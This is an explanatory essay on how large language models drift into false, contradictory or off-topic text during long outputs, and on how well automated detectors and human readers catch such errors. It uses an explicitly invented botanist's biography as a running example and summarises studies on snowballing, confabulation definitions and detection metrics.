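# Detecting from a model's text that it has lost the thread

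## What it means for a model to lose the thread

A large language model writes by continuing the text it is given, such as a question, a document or a task. Partway through, it sometimes starts to describe events that never happened, contradict what it wrote earlier, or discuss a subject nobody asked about. Its grammar almost always remains correct, and its tone stays as confident as before. Detecting these failures from the text alone is harder than it sounds, and much of the difficulty comes from the way a model writes.

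### One token at a time

Models write in tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a token as a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, though very common sequences usually get their own token. At each step, the model takes the user's request and all the text written so far as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and higher values make it more likely to pick the others. The random seed, a number used to start the random number generator, determines which token a particular draw selects.

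In symbols, the probability of an answer made of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, given a request x, is

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Every factor has all the earlier tokens to the right of its bar, and that is how a mistake travels. Suppose a model is writing the life of Joan Pettifer, an invented botanist who studied at Leeds. The text has reached "She took her degree at the University of", and the model gives Leeds a probability of 0.5 and Edinburgh 0.4. Four times in ten, then, the draw lands on Edinburgh. Nothing in the procedure goes back to delete it. When a later sentence needs a place for her doctorate, the text already contains Edinburgh, and more Edinburgh is a likely way for such a text to continue. The wrong university has become a premise. (The model may still write a correction further on, but that too has to come up in a draw.)

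Here is the finished biography, cut into 12 claims.

| Claim | What the model wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joan Pettifer was a British botanist. | Right |
| 2 | She came from Hull. | Right |
| 3 | Her father taught chemistry at a school. | Right |
| 4 | During the war she worked in a seed laboratory. | Right |
| 5 | She took her degree at the University of Edinburgh. | Wrong: it was Leeds |
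| 6 | Edinburgh also awarded her doctorate. | Wrong, builds on claim 5 |
| 7 | Edinburgh's professor of botany supervised her thesis. | Wrong, builds on claim 5 |
| 8 | Her speciality was mosses. | Right |
| 9 | She led an expedition to Iceland in 1956. | Wrong, unrelated to claim 5 |
| 10 | Her field guide to British mosses came out in 1968. | Right |
| 11 | In retirement she taught at her old university, Edinburgh. | Wrong, builds on claim 5 |
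| 12 | She died in 1999. | Wrong, unrelated to claim 5 |

Half the claims are wrong, and the wrong ones are scattered among the correct ones. Claim 11 stems from an error six claims earlier, while claim 12 is a separate error. To a reader who doesn't already know Pettifer's life, all 12 sentences look equally plausible.

*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) points out that older text generators planned their content explicitly before writing it, whereas a modern model predicts token by token with no structure laid down in advance, and tends to favour local coherence over the structure of the whole text. Not every unlikely word the model samples does harm. "Edinburgh" rules out the truth, but "studied" instead of "took her degree" does not. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction formally, with a measure of drift that rises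 above zero only once the text has settled on a meaning from which the correct one can no longer be recovered.

The premise effect also shows up in experiments. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong sums in the history. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer did not show the effect, so it is not a fixed property of language models. However, the text in which an error can remain may be very long. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, lists a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens for those models. It also lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens per request, which is about the length of a fair-sized novel at three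 or four characters per token.

### The forms of drift

A long output drifts when its claims, point by point, lose the support of the task, the sources or what the text correctly established earlier. A grounded claim has such support, whether from the given sources, the record of what happened or checkable fact. Spataru and colleagues use the narrower term "semantic drift" for text that leaves the subject of the prompt, with "a growing deterioration in relevance, coherence, or truthfulness". A single wrong date in ten pages is an error but not a growing deterioration, and most people would not say the writer had lost the thread.

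The most troublesome form of losing the thread is stating unsupported facts. Spataru and colleagues collected biographies from Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, including one of the actor Matthew Perry. It begins well but ends by falsely placing him at the University of Southern California and in the Sigma Chi fraternity. The researchers found possible sources for the error: Perry had intended to enrol at that university, his father's Wikipedia page has the same phrasing about the fraternity, and a different Perry attended the university. The false ending reads well largely because it contains bits of truth attached to the wrong person.

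Readers can detect a self-contradiction without outside knowledge, but they have to remember what the text said earlier. Spataru and colleagues give an example in which the rapper Iggy Azalea is born on 7 June 1990 in one sentence and in 1989 in the next. Few readers would catch the contradiction if forty pages separated the two sentences. Changing a single word can also reverse a text's meaning. To test automatic measures of text quality, *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) plants faults in clean passages, and one of them turns "You may opt out at any time" into "You may opt in at any time". The altered sentence is good English, so a reader can tell it is wrong only from the rest of the document.

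A text can also leave its assigned task without saying anything false. In *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025), a model received the deliberately misleading opening "The bat flew out of the cave and hit the". It continued with "ground" and then stated that "Batman is a fictional superhero created by Bob Kane" and Bill Finger. Fact-checking alone would not catch this statement, because it is true but irrelevant to a passage about an animal. Spataru and colleagues therefore count correct but irrelevant statements as errors, such as a line about Mariah Carey in a biography of Iggy Azalea.

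A model can also lose the thread by repeating itself or writing gibberish. One of the Llama 2 biographies, of Queen Suthida of Thailand, reaches her career as a flight attendant and then starts repeating itself, calling her a former actress, a former model, a former beauty queen, a former Miss Thailand, a former Miss Universe. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) includes a story that begins with a girl finding a mysterious stone in a seaside town. By chapter 19 it contains strings such as "rippling outward positively influenced neighboring townspeople inspiring hope restoration progress". This is the only form of drift that is obvious at a glance. Software can often detect it without analysing the text, because a model stuck in a loop tends to run until it hits the output limit. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses such cut-off answers as a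 proxy for lost coherence. With 200,000 tokens of context, one model it tested, GLM-4.6, had a cut-off rate of 11.6% and a fabrication rate of 78.6%, so checking only for loops would have missed most of what was going wrong with that model.

These forms can occur together. The Suthida passage is both a loop and a list of false facts. The Pettifer biography stays on topic and never contradicts itself. All six of its faults are unsupported facts, and the three that build on claim 5 make the text more consistent.

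### What an observer has to work with

An observer is any person or program that judges the text without seeing the model's internal activity. What an observer can find out depends on what information is available besides the text.

Someone with only the final text can look for loops, contradictions and departures from the topic. They can't judge claim 5 this way, because nothing in the biography contradicts Edinburgh.

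Some systems also show the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If the reasoning about Pettifer wavered between Leeds and Edinburgh, that would be a useful clue. But according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers, the reasoning text that Claude models return is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. The company's current models return no reasoning text by default. A summary that shows no hesitation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the summarizing model may have left the hesitation out.

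False claims are much easier to detect when the observer has sources to check them against. With an obituary of Pettifer, an observer could refute claim 5 in a minute. For an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by using software tools, the equivalent source is the run, which is the full record of its written thoughts, its actions and what the environment returned. If the agent's final report mentions a successful test but the run contains no test, the observer can tell that the report is false.

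The remaining kind of access is the ability to resample, which means asking the same model the same question again with randomness on and comparing the answers. Resampling requires no sources, but it does require the model or an account with the company that runs it, and someone who receives a finished document by email usually has neither. These kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most, because a newspaper's fact-checker may have every source but no way to resample, while an automated monitor inside a chat service may be able to resample but have no sources.

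Researchers also sort detection methods by access. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* gives the usual scheme, in which black-box methods examine only the generated text, gray-box methods also use signals such as token probabilities, and white-box methods read the model's internal representations. Providers decide whether to release token probabilities. GPT-4's were not available when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they built a version of their method that doesn't need them. White-box methods require the model's own files and don't examine the text, so for someone who has only the text, their results are useful mainly as a comparison that shows how much the text leaves out.

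### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Most people call a model's false statements hallucinations, and the word is now used for nearly every kind of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. "Confabulation" was supposed to be more exact, but it now has two definitions that don't match, from two papers co-authored by Yarin Gal of Oxford.

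Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D) under identical instructions. They exclude consistent errors, such as a misconception learned from the training data. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the OATML research group's blog post about the paper, turns the definition into a simple test of asking again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes.

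Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in its clinical sense, in which a patient fills the gap left by a missing memory. They therefore test whether the model can produce the right answer at all, putting each question to it in up to 30 paraphrases, with several sets of instructions and five settings for random sampling. If every answer is wrong and none admits uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If any variant brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If the right answer never appears but the model admits uncertainty at least once, they classify the case separately and do not count it as a hallucination.

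One example shows how the definitions differ. A user asks four models where Joan Pettifer took her degree. The right answer is Leeds, and the first answer in each row is the one the user received.

| Model | Same wording, asked four times | Reworded questions | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edinburgh, Leeds, Glasgow, Edinburgh | Sometimes Leeds | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
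| B | Edinburgh every time | Always Edinburgh | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| C | Edinburgh, Glasgow, Durham, Glasgow | Varied, never Leeds | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| D | Edinburgh every time | Sometimes Leeds | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |

Model C satisfies both definitions and model D satisfies neither, so the two sets overlap, but neither contains the other. The practical danger is that a product that "detects confabulations" in the 2024 sense, which should flag model A, will miss model B, the clearest case in the 2026 sense.

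The label Kim and colleagues give an error also depends on how many paraphrases they try and how they prompt the model. An extra paraphrase can change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound. An instruction inviting the model to admit it did not know cut confabulations from 36% of the wrong answers to 4%, and most of the rest became expressions of uncertainty.

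Neither side's use of the word has become standard. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, still uses it for answers that conflict across repeated samples. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) deliberately avoid it, partly so as not to make models sound human, and use "randomness" and "prompt-agnostic errors" instead. One of their examples shows why the difference is worth naming. Two versions of the model Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a pregnant patient tested for Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, one version's choice kept changing, while the other chose tetracycline each time, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark scores the two errors identically, but only the first version would have given some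 warning to a doctor who asked twice.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest terms for an observer. It takes the model's most likely answer to a question and, if that answer is wrong, samples 15 more with randomness on. If all 16 mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent; otherwise it is inconsistent. Two answers mean the same thing when each entails the other, which is to say that if either is true, the other must be too, as with "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris." In the table, A and C make inconsistent errors, while B and D make self-consistent ones. These terms describe what an observer can find by resampling and assume nothing about what the model has stored. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues propose, is high when resampled answers spread over many meanings and zero when they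 all share one, so it can't detect the errors that B and D make. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a University of Oxford news release (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score. Researchers usually measure how good these scores are with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong item as more suspect than a random right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

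Suppose a detector scores the Pettifer biography from 0 to 100, as follows.

| Claim | 9 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 90 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Status | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

Six wrong claims and six right ones make 36 pairs. Claims 9, 7 and 12 outscore all six right claims, claim 6 outscores five of them, claim 11 outscores four, and claim 5 outscores three. So 30 of the 36 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

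An AUROC measures how well a detector ranks items, but someone still has to choose the cut-off for flagging them. That choice determines the false alarm rate, the share of sound items that the detector flags as faulty. With a cut-off of 60, the detector flags five claims. Four are wrong, and the fifth is claim 10, the genuine field guide, so the false alarm rate is one in six, or 17%. The detector misses two wrong claims, 11 and 5. Claim 5, the error that three others build on, has the lowest score of the six wrong claims. To catch it, the cut-off has to come down to 30, where the detector also flags claims 10, 4 and 2, half of the correct claims. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases.

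## How errors enter and spread through a long output

A long text contains more errors than a short one even if its error rate never changes. A model that gets each claim right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has a 37% chance of writing 100 claims without a mistake (0.99^100). If the rate were constant, every claim would be equally likely to be wrong, and an observer couldn't use the rate to decide where to look. In practice, errors are more common in some places than in others, although researchers disagree about why, and the effect varies a good deal between models.

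### Wrong answers and their explanations

Errors that lead to more errors are usually called snowballing, a name that comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third of the questions asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. All of these take several steps to work out, but GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98%, with the explanation coming afterwards. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrote that it was not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.

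The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, about each false claim from its explanations. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Llama 2 70B, added in the final version (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), rejected 94%. So the models mostly had the knowledge to avoid these claims, but made them anyway once the wrong answer was in the text. A detailed explanation given after an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is correct.

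Telling the models to think step by step helped a lot. They got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained snowballed claims, because a mistake in the middle of the reasoning can do the same damage as one in the first word. In one flight problem, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city that had two, invented the third, and then routed the journey through it. (The researchers designed the questions to trip the models, and GPT-4 answered only 17% correctly without the step-by-step instruction, so these figures don't show how common snowballing is in ordinary use.)

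A model can also carry a wrong number forward through a long output. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with its reasoning mode off. At each step it had to number the entry, copy a code and add two integers. In 20 undisturbed runs it never miscounted. Serval then raised one entry number in the model's history by 10, at about step 100. In all 20 runs the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

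In a separate test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step. This broke the count in all 20 runs, and on one of the two machines, 63% of lines had a wrong number. The model still got the code and the sum wrong less than 1% of the time, so a reader who checked any one line's arithmetic would usually have found it correct. Running totals, entry numbers and dates that depend on earlier dates therefore need checking against the source rather than the line above.

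A wrong number gets harder to spot once other text builds on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a chain of four agents turned planted wrong figures into calculations and then into prose. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0% at the first stage to 50.9% at the last.

### Right first, wrong later

Spataru and colleagues looked at where in a text the errors fall. They labelled every fact in 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B as correct or wrong, and measured how cleanly each biography divides into a correct part followed by a wrong part. Their semantic drift score tries every place to split the text and keeps the best:

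drift score = max over k of ½ × (share of the first k facts that are correct + share of the remaining N − k facts that are wrong)

Here N is the number of facts, and k must leave at least m facts on each side, so that one or two facts at either end can't decide the result. The best k is the drift point. A text whose correct facts all come before its wrong ones scores 1.

These are the possible splits of the Pettifer biography, with m set to 3.

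| Claims before the split | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right before it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Share wrong after it | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.83 | **0.88** | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The drift point comes after claim 4, just before Edinburgh appears, and the score is 0.88. But two of the eight claims after that point are correct.

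The Llama 2 70B biographies averaged 0.78. Smaller Llama 2 models, Falcon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all scored between 0.76 and 0.80, although GPT-4 got far more facts right overall. The drift point, where the wrong part begins, fell within the first tenth of the facts in 37% of the Llama 2 70B biographies, and fewer than 7% reached ten correct facts before the first wrong one. A reader who skimmed the opening and checked only the last page would have missed most of the errors.

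A high score is easier to get than it looks, because the formula picks the best split after seeing the labels. This pushes the score up even when the order is random, so the value of about 0.5 that Spataru and colleagues expect from a text with no clear order would be right only for a split chosen in advance. Twelve claims are also too few to show much. Of the 924 ways to arrange six right and six wrong claims, 50, or about 5%, score at least as high as the Pettifer biography.

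To deal with this, the researchers took the biographies that scored 0.75 or more, about 40% of the total, and shuffled the labels of each one 1,000 times. On average, fewer than 2% of the shuffled versions scored as high as the original. That is good evidence of a correct-then-wrong order in those biographies. The average of 0.78 doesn't by itself show much about the rest.

### Larger models start better and still get worse

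Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared error rates at the start and end of responses from 11 open models. They belong to the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families and have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The prompts came from three benchmarks: one of biographies, one of open-domain questions, and one of subjects taken from real chatbot conversations. A Claude model split each response into claims and checked them, using web search for the first two benchmarks and a fixed collection of web pages for the third. Chakrabarti then estimated how the chance of an unsupported claim changes with its position, allowing for some responses being harder than others. The relative rise is

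(error rate at the end − error rate at the start) ÷ error rate at the start.

Both headline results come from Qwen3's biographies. The error rate at the start fell sevenfold, from 97.0% in the smallest model to 13.8% in the largest. The relative rise in the error rate grew 39-fold, from 5.8% in the 1.7B model (the smallest with a statistically clear rise) to 229.6% in the 32B model.

| Qwen3 model | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points |
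|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 7.1 |
| 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 24.3 |
| 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 17.7 |
| 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 15.2 |
| 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 22.3 |

The 32B model's rate of wrong claims starts at 13.8% and rises by 229.6%, which adds about 32 percentage points and brings it near 45%. That is a serious decline in accuracy, but the relative rise is large mainly because the starting rate is small. If the 4B model's rate rose by the same 32 points, its relative rise would be only 48%. The 1.7B model starts at 90.1% and can't go above 100%, so its relative rise could never exceed 11%. Much of the 39-fold growth therefore comes from dividing by a smaller starting rate.

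The last column comes from a simpler straight-line fit in Chakrabarti's appendix, which is why it gives the 32B model 22 points instead of 32. By that measure, the 4B and 32B models get worse at about the same pace. The 32B model is still more reliable overall, with support for 65% of its biographical claims, compared with 28% for the 4B model. "Reliability scales inversely" therefore overstates these figures. However, a spot check of the opening is a worse guide to the rest of the text when the model is larger. A 1.7B biography is almost all wrong at both the beginning and the end, whereas a 32B biography can open with a nearly error-free paragraph and end with half its claims unsupported.

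The trend isn't uniform either. On the biographies, OLMo's 32B model had a smaller relative rise than its 7B model, and the estimate was so uncertain that there may have been no rise. On the subjects from real conversations, Qwen3-14B had a smaller relative rise than Qwen3-8B.

### Errors next to errors

Chakrabarti also measured follow-on errors, which are unsupported claims that come directly after another unsupported claim, but only for the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B on the open-domain questions. A response can be wrong throughout because its subject is hard, and it would then look as if each error had led to the next. Chakrabarti therefore used only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

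In the 8B model's responses, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 50% of those that followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. For the 0.6B model, the rates were 74% and 80%, a ratio of 1.08, and the two models in between had ratios of 1.40 and 1.54. The ratio rises with model size, but once again the rate after a supported claim falls. The gap between the two rates was 20 or 21 percentage points for each of the three larger models.

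By this measure, the follow-on errors in the Pettifer biography are claims 6, 7 and 12. Three of the five claims that come after a wrong claim are wrong, compared with three of the six that come after a right one, so the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Claim 12, the date of death, counts as a follow-on error although it has nothing to do with claim 11. Claim 11 repeats the Edinburgh mistake but doesn't count, because claim 10, about a field guide, is correct. The ratio would also rise if a model knew little about one part of a person's life and got several facts in that passage wrong independently.

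To test for a causal link, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. Wherever a model's token probabilities diverged sharply from those of a larger model, the intervention made the most divergent tokens less likely. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%. This suggests that sampling particular tokens causes errors beyond those explained by gaps in the model's knowledge. The method needs the probabilities of both models, so an observer with only the text can't use it. But the observer can use the fact that errors cluster. One confirmed error is a good reason to check the next claim, particularly because semantic entropy scored follow-on errors about 30% lower than the first error in a response.

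### Running out of facts

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that errors spread much less in GPT-4o. The researchers asked it for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in the shortest biographies to 90.5% in the longest, and the researchers tested three explanations for the fall.

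The researchers tested whether early errors cause later ones. They falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% without the planted error. They also tested whether a long preceding text by itself reduces accuracy. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92% accurate whether 100 or 400 words on early life came before it.

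The best-supported explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words divided equally between two topics. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with one topic per response and 88.3% with two. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains. A longer response on the same narrow subject has to include more obscure details, which the model is less likely to get right. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru added details missing from the 100-word version, including the year of a promotion, which was wrong.

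These results are more consistent with snowballing than they first appear. Hardly anything later in a biography depends on an actor's exact birth date, so that planted error had little chance to spread. In the prime-number questions, the whole explanation depends on the first word. The Edinburgh claim falls in between, because three of the seven later claims in the Pettifer biography depend on it. An observer who can verify only some early claims should start with the ones that later claims depend on.

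Zhao and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and almost none between errors in claims further apart. They call this correlation weak, but it is not negligible when errors are as rare as GPT-4o's. If 9% of the claims in a text are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim has about an 18% chance of being wrong right after a wrong claim, and 8% right after a correct one.

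### Long reasoning and random errors

The studies of biographies count wrong claims in a single text. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead had models attempt the same task at least 30 times, and asked how much of the error was consistent and how much was random. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, and the first three also on programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their starting point is a standard split from statistics:

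error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The measure they call error-incoherence is the share that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = sum of the variances over all questions ÷ sum of the errors over all questions

It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is random. The word does not mean gibberish here, since each answer can read perfectly well.

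If a programming task has one pass-or-fail test and p is the share of attempts that pass, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at each of two tasks.

| | Attempts passed | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Task B | 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

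The error-incoherence is 0.25 ÷ 1.50, or 17%. Now suppose a better model passes task A 27 times out of 30 and does no better on task B. Task A's error drops to 0.10, of which 0.09 is variance. The total error falls from 1.50 to 0.60, but error-incoherence rises to 0.34 ÷ 0.60, or 57%. A high value therefore doesn't mean that a model makes many errors, only that the ones it makes tend to change from one attempt to the next. (The main multiple-choice results use a more elaborate version based on probabilities, which gave the same overall pattern as the simpler ones.)

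Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every model tested. This could just reflect difficulty, because models write more on harder questions. So Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and calculated error-incoherence for each half. Errors in the longer attempts were clearly more random, although average accuracy was about the same. They got the same result on the programming tasks when they split the attempts by number of actions.

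This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but it doesn't prove that length causes the randomness. An attempt may be long because the model made a mistake early and spent the remaining steps trying to recover. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Length is therefore a warning sign mainly when an attempt is longer than other attempts at the same question. For example, a 40-step attempt is much more suspicious if the others took 15 steps than if they also took 40.

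In *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of reasoning paths and found that models get stuck in flawed patterns, some common to all the models studied and some specific to one. Someone who has learned to recognise one model's flawed patterns may therefore have to start again with another model.

### Gaps in the evidence on current models

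None of these experiments includes a leading model from late 2026. Serval's October 2026 experiment uses an 8B model released in 2025. Chakrabarti tested no model larger than 32B and kept every model's reasoning mode off. Zhao and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Size alone probably doesn't solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues repeated their running-sum test on much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, also without reasoning. With a correct history, these models were almost perfect after 100 turns, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Reasoning looks more promising, because it removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, GPT-5 could carry out up to 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 up to 432, but the researchers did not plant errors in either model's history.

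A running sum is also an easy case, because the model can recompute each step from numbers in its context. When it writes a biography from memory, it has nothing to recompute, and reasoning can't supply a fact it never learned. None of these studies measured how the error rate changes from the first page to the last when a current reasoning model writes a long factual report.

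## How well people notice errors when they read

Reading a text is the easiest way to check it, and many organisations depend on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. How well this works depends on how many errors people notice.

Surveys can't show how well readers notice errors, because people can only report the errors they noticed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. About two-thirds of those who used language models said they had come across false output, and of the people who had come across it, 58% said they recognised it by its poor content. One respondent said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". To find out how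 many errors readers miss, researchers have to plant errors in a text and count how many go unnoticed.

### Planted errors in short arguments

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Critical or Compliant?*, showing 800 crowd workers one item each. Each item consisted of a picture, a short description of a social situation, a step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a verdict. GPT-4V wrote the arguments, and two annotators checked that they contained no errors. The researchers then introduced one of three kinds of error into some of the arguments. For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to deny its original claim, so that it contradicted the rest of the argument. For an invention, they added a plausible detail found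 in neither the picture nor the description.

Each participant first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Readers who flagged an error | d-prime | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 0.86 |
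| Invention | 66.3% | 1.4 | 0.85 |

The flagging rates are hard to interpret on their own. Someone who flipped a coin would flag half of the omissions, which is more than these readers did, but would also flag half of the clean arguments. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", takes both rates into account:

d′ = z(share of flawed items flagged) − z(share of clean items flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. For omissions, z(39.4%) is −0.27 and z(15.5%) is −1.02, so d-prime is 0.75, compared with 0 for the coin-flipper.

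The formula is based on the idea that every item arouses some suspicion, and a reader flags the items that exceed a personal threshold. D-prime is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed items and the average for clean ones. A more cautious reader has a lower threshold and flags more of both, but the distance stays the same. Suppose one reader of the Pettifer biography flags four of the six wrong claims and one of the six right ones, while another flags five wrong claims and two right ones. Both have a d-prime of 1.4, so the second reader catches more errors only because of a lower threshold.

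If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, d-prime also converts into an AUROC. A random argument with an omission would look more suspect than a random clean one 70% of the time, compared with about 85% for the other two errors. (Each participant judged only one item, so these are figures for the group. Pooling people with different thresholds usually makes the group look slightly less sensitive than its members. How often a flag is right also depends on how common errors are.)

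Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have noticed the missing step but not counted it as an error because they thought it too obvious to need stating.

The participants were crowd workers rather than experts, and they read short arguments that made moral judgements about scenes with pictures. The researchers also asked everyone directly whether there was an error. Ordinary readers are seldom asked this, so they may well catch fewer. The rate for invented details probably overstates how well people notice errors the most, because participants could check those details against the picture, whereas someone reading the Pettifer biography has nothing to compare Edinburgh with.

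### How the verdict and the tone affect readers

Participants who agreed with a verdict flagged fewer errors in the reasoning behind it. The correlation between agreement and flagging was −0.29, and between trust and flagging it was −0.45. Among people who read flawed arguments, those who flagged an error rated their trust in the system 1.99 on average, and those who missed it rated it 3.12, close to the 3.23 for arguments without errors. These correlations can't show whether agreeing made people miss errors, since spotting an error is also a good reason to disagree.

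The design allows a better test because the verdict matched the benchmark's label on only half of the items. The table shows the published rates after conversion for each half.

| Reasoning | Flagged, right verdict | d-prime | Flagged, wrong verdict | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | | 27% | |
| Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Invention | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |

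Readers flagged far fewer errors when the verdict was right, but they also raised far fewer false alarms, and their d-prime was no lower. A right verdict seems to make people less willing to flag an argument, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The main benefit of converting the rates to d-prime is that it distinguishes this from readers paying less attention, which can't be done from the rates for flawed arguments alone.

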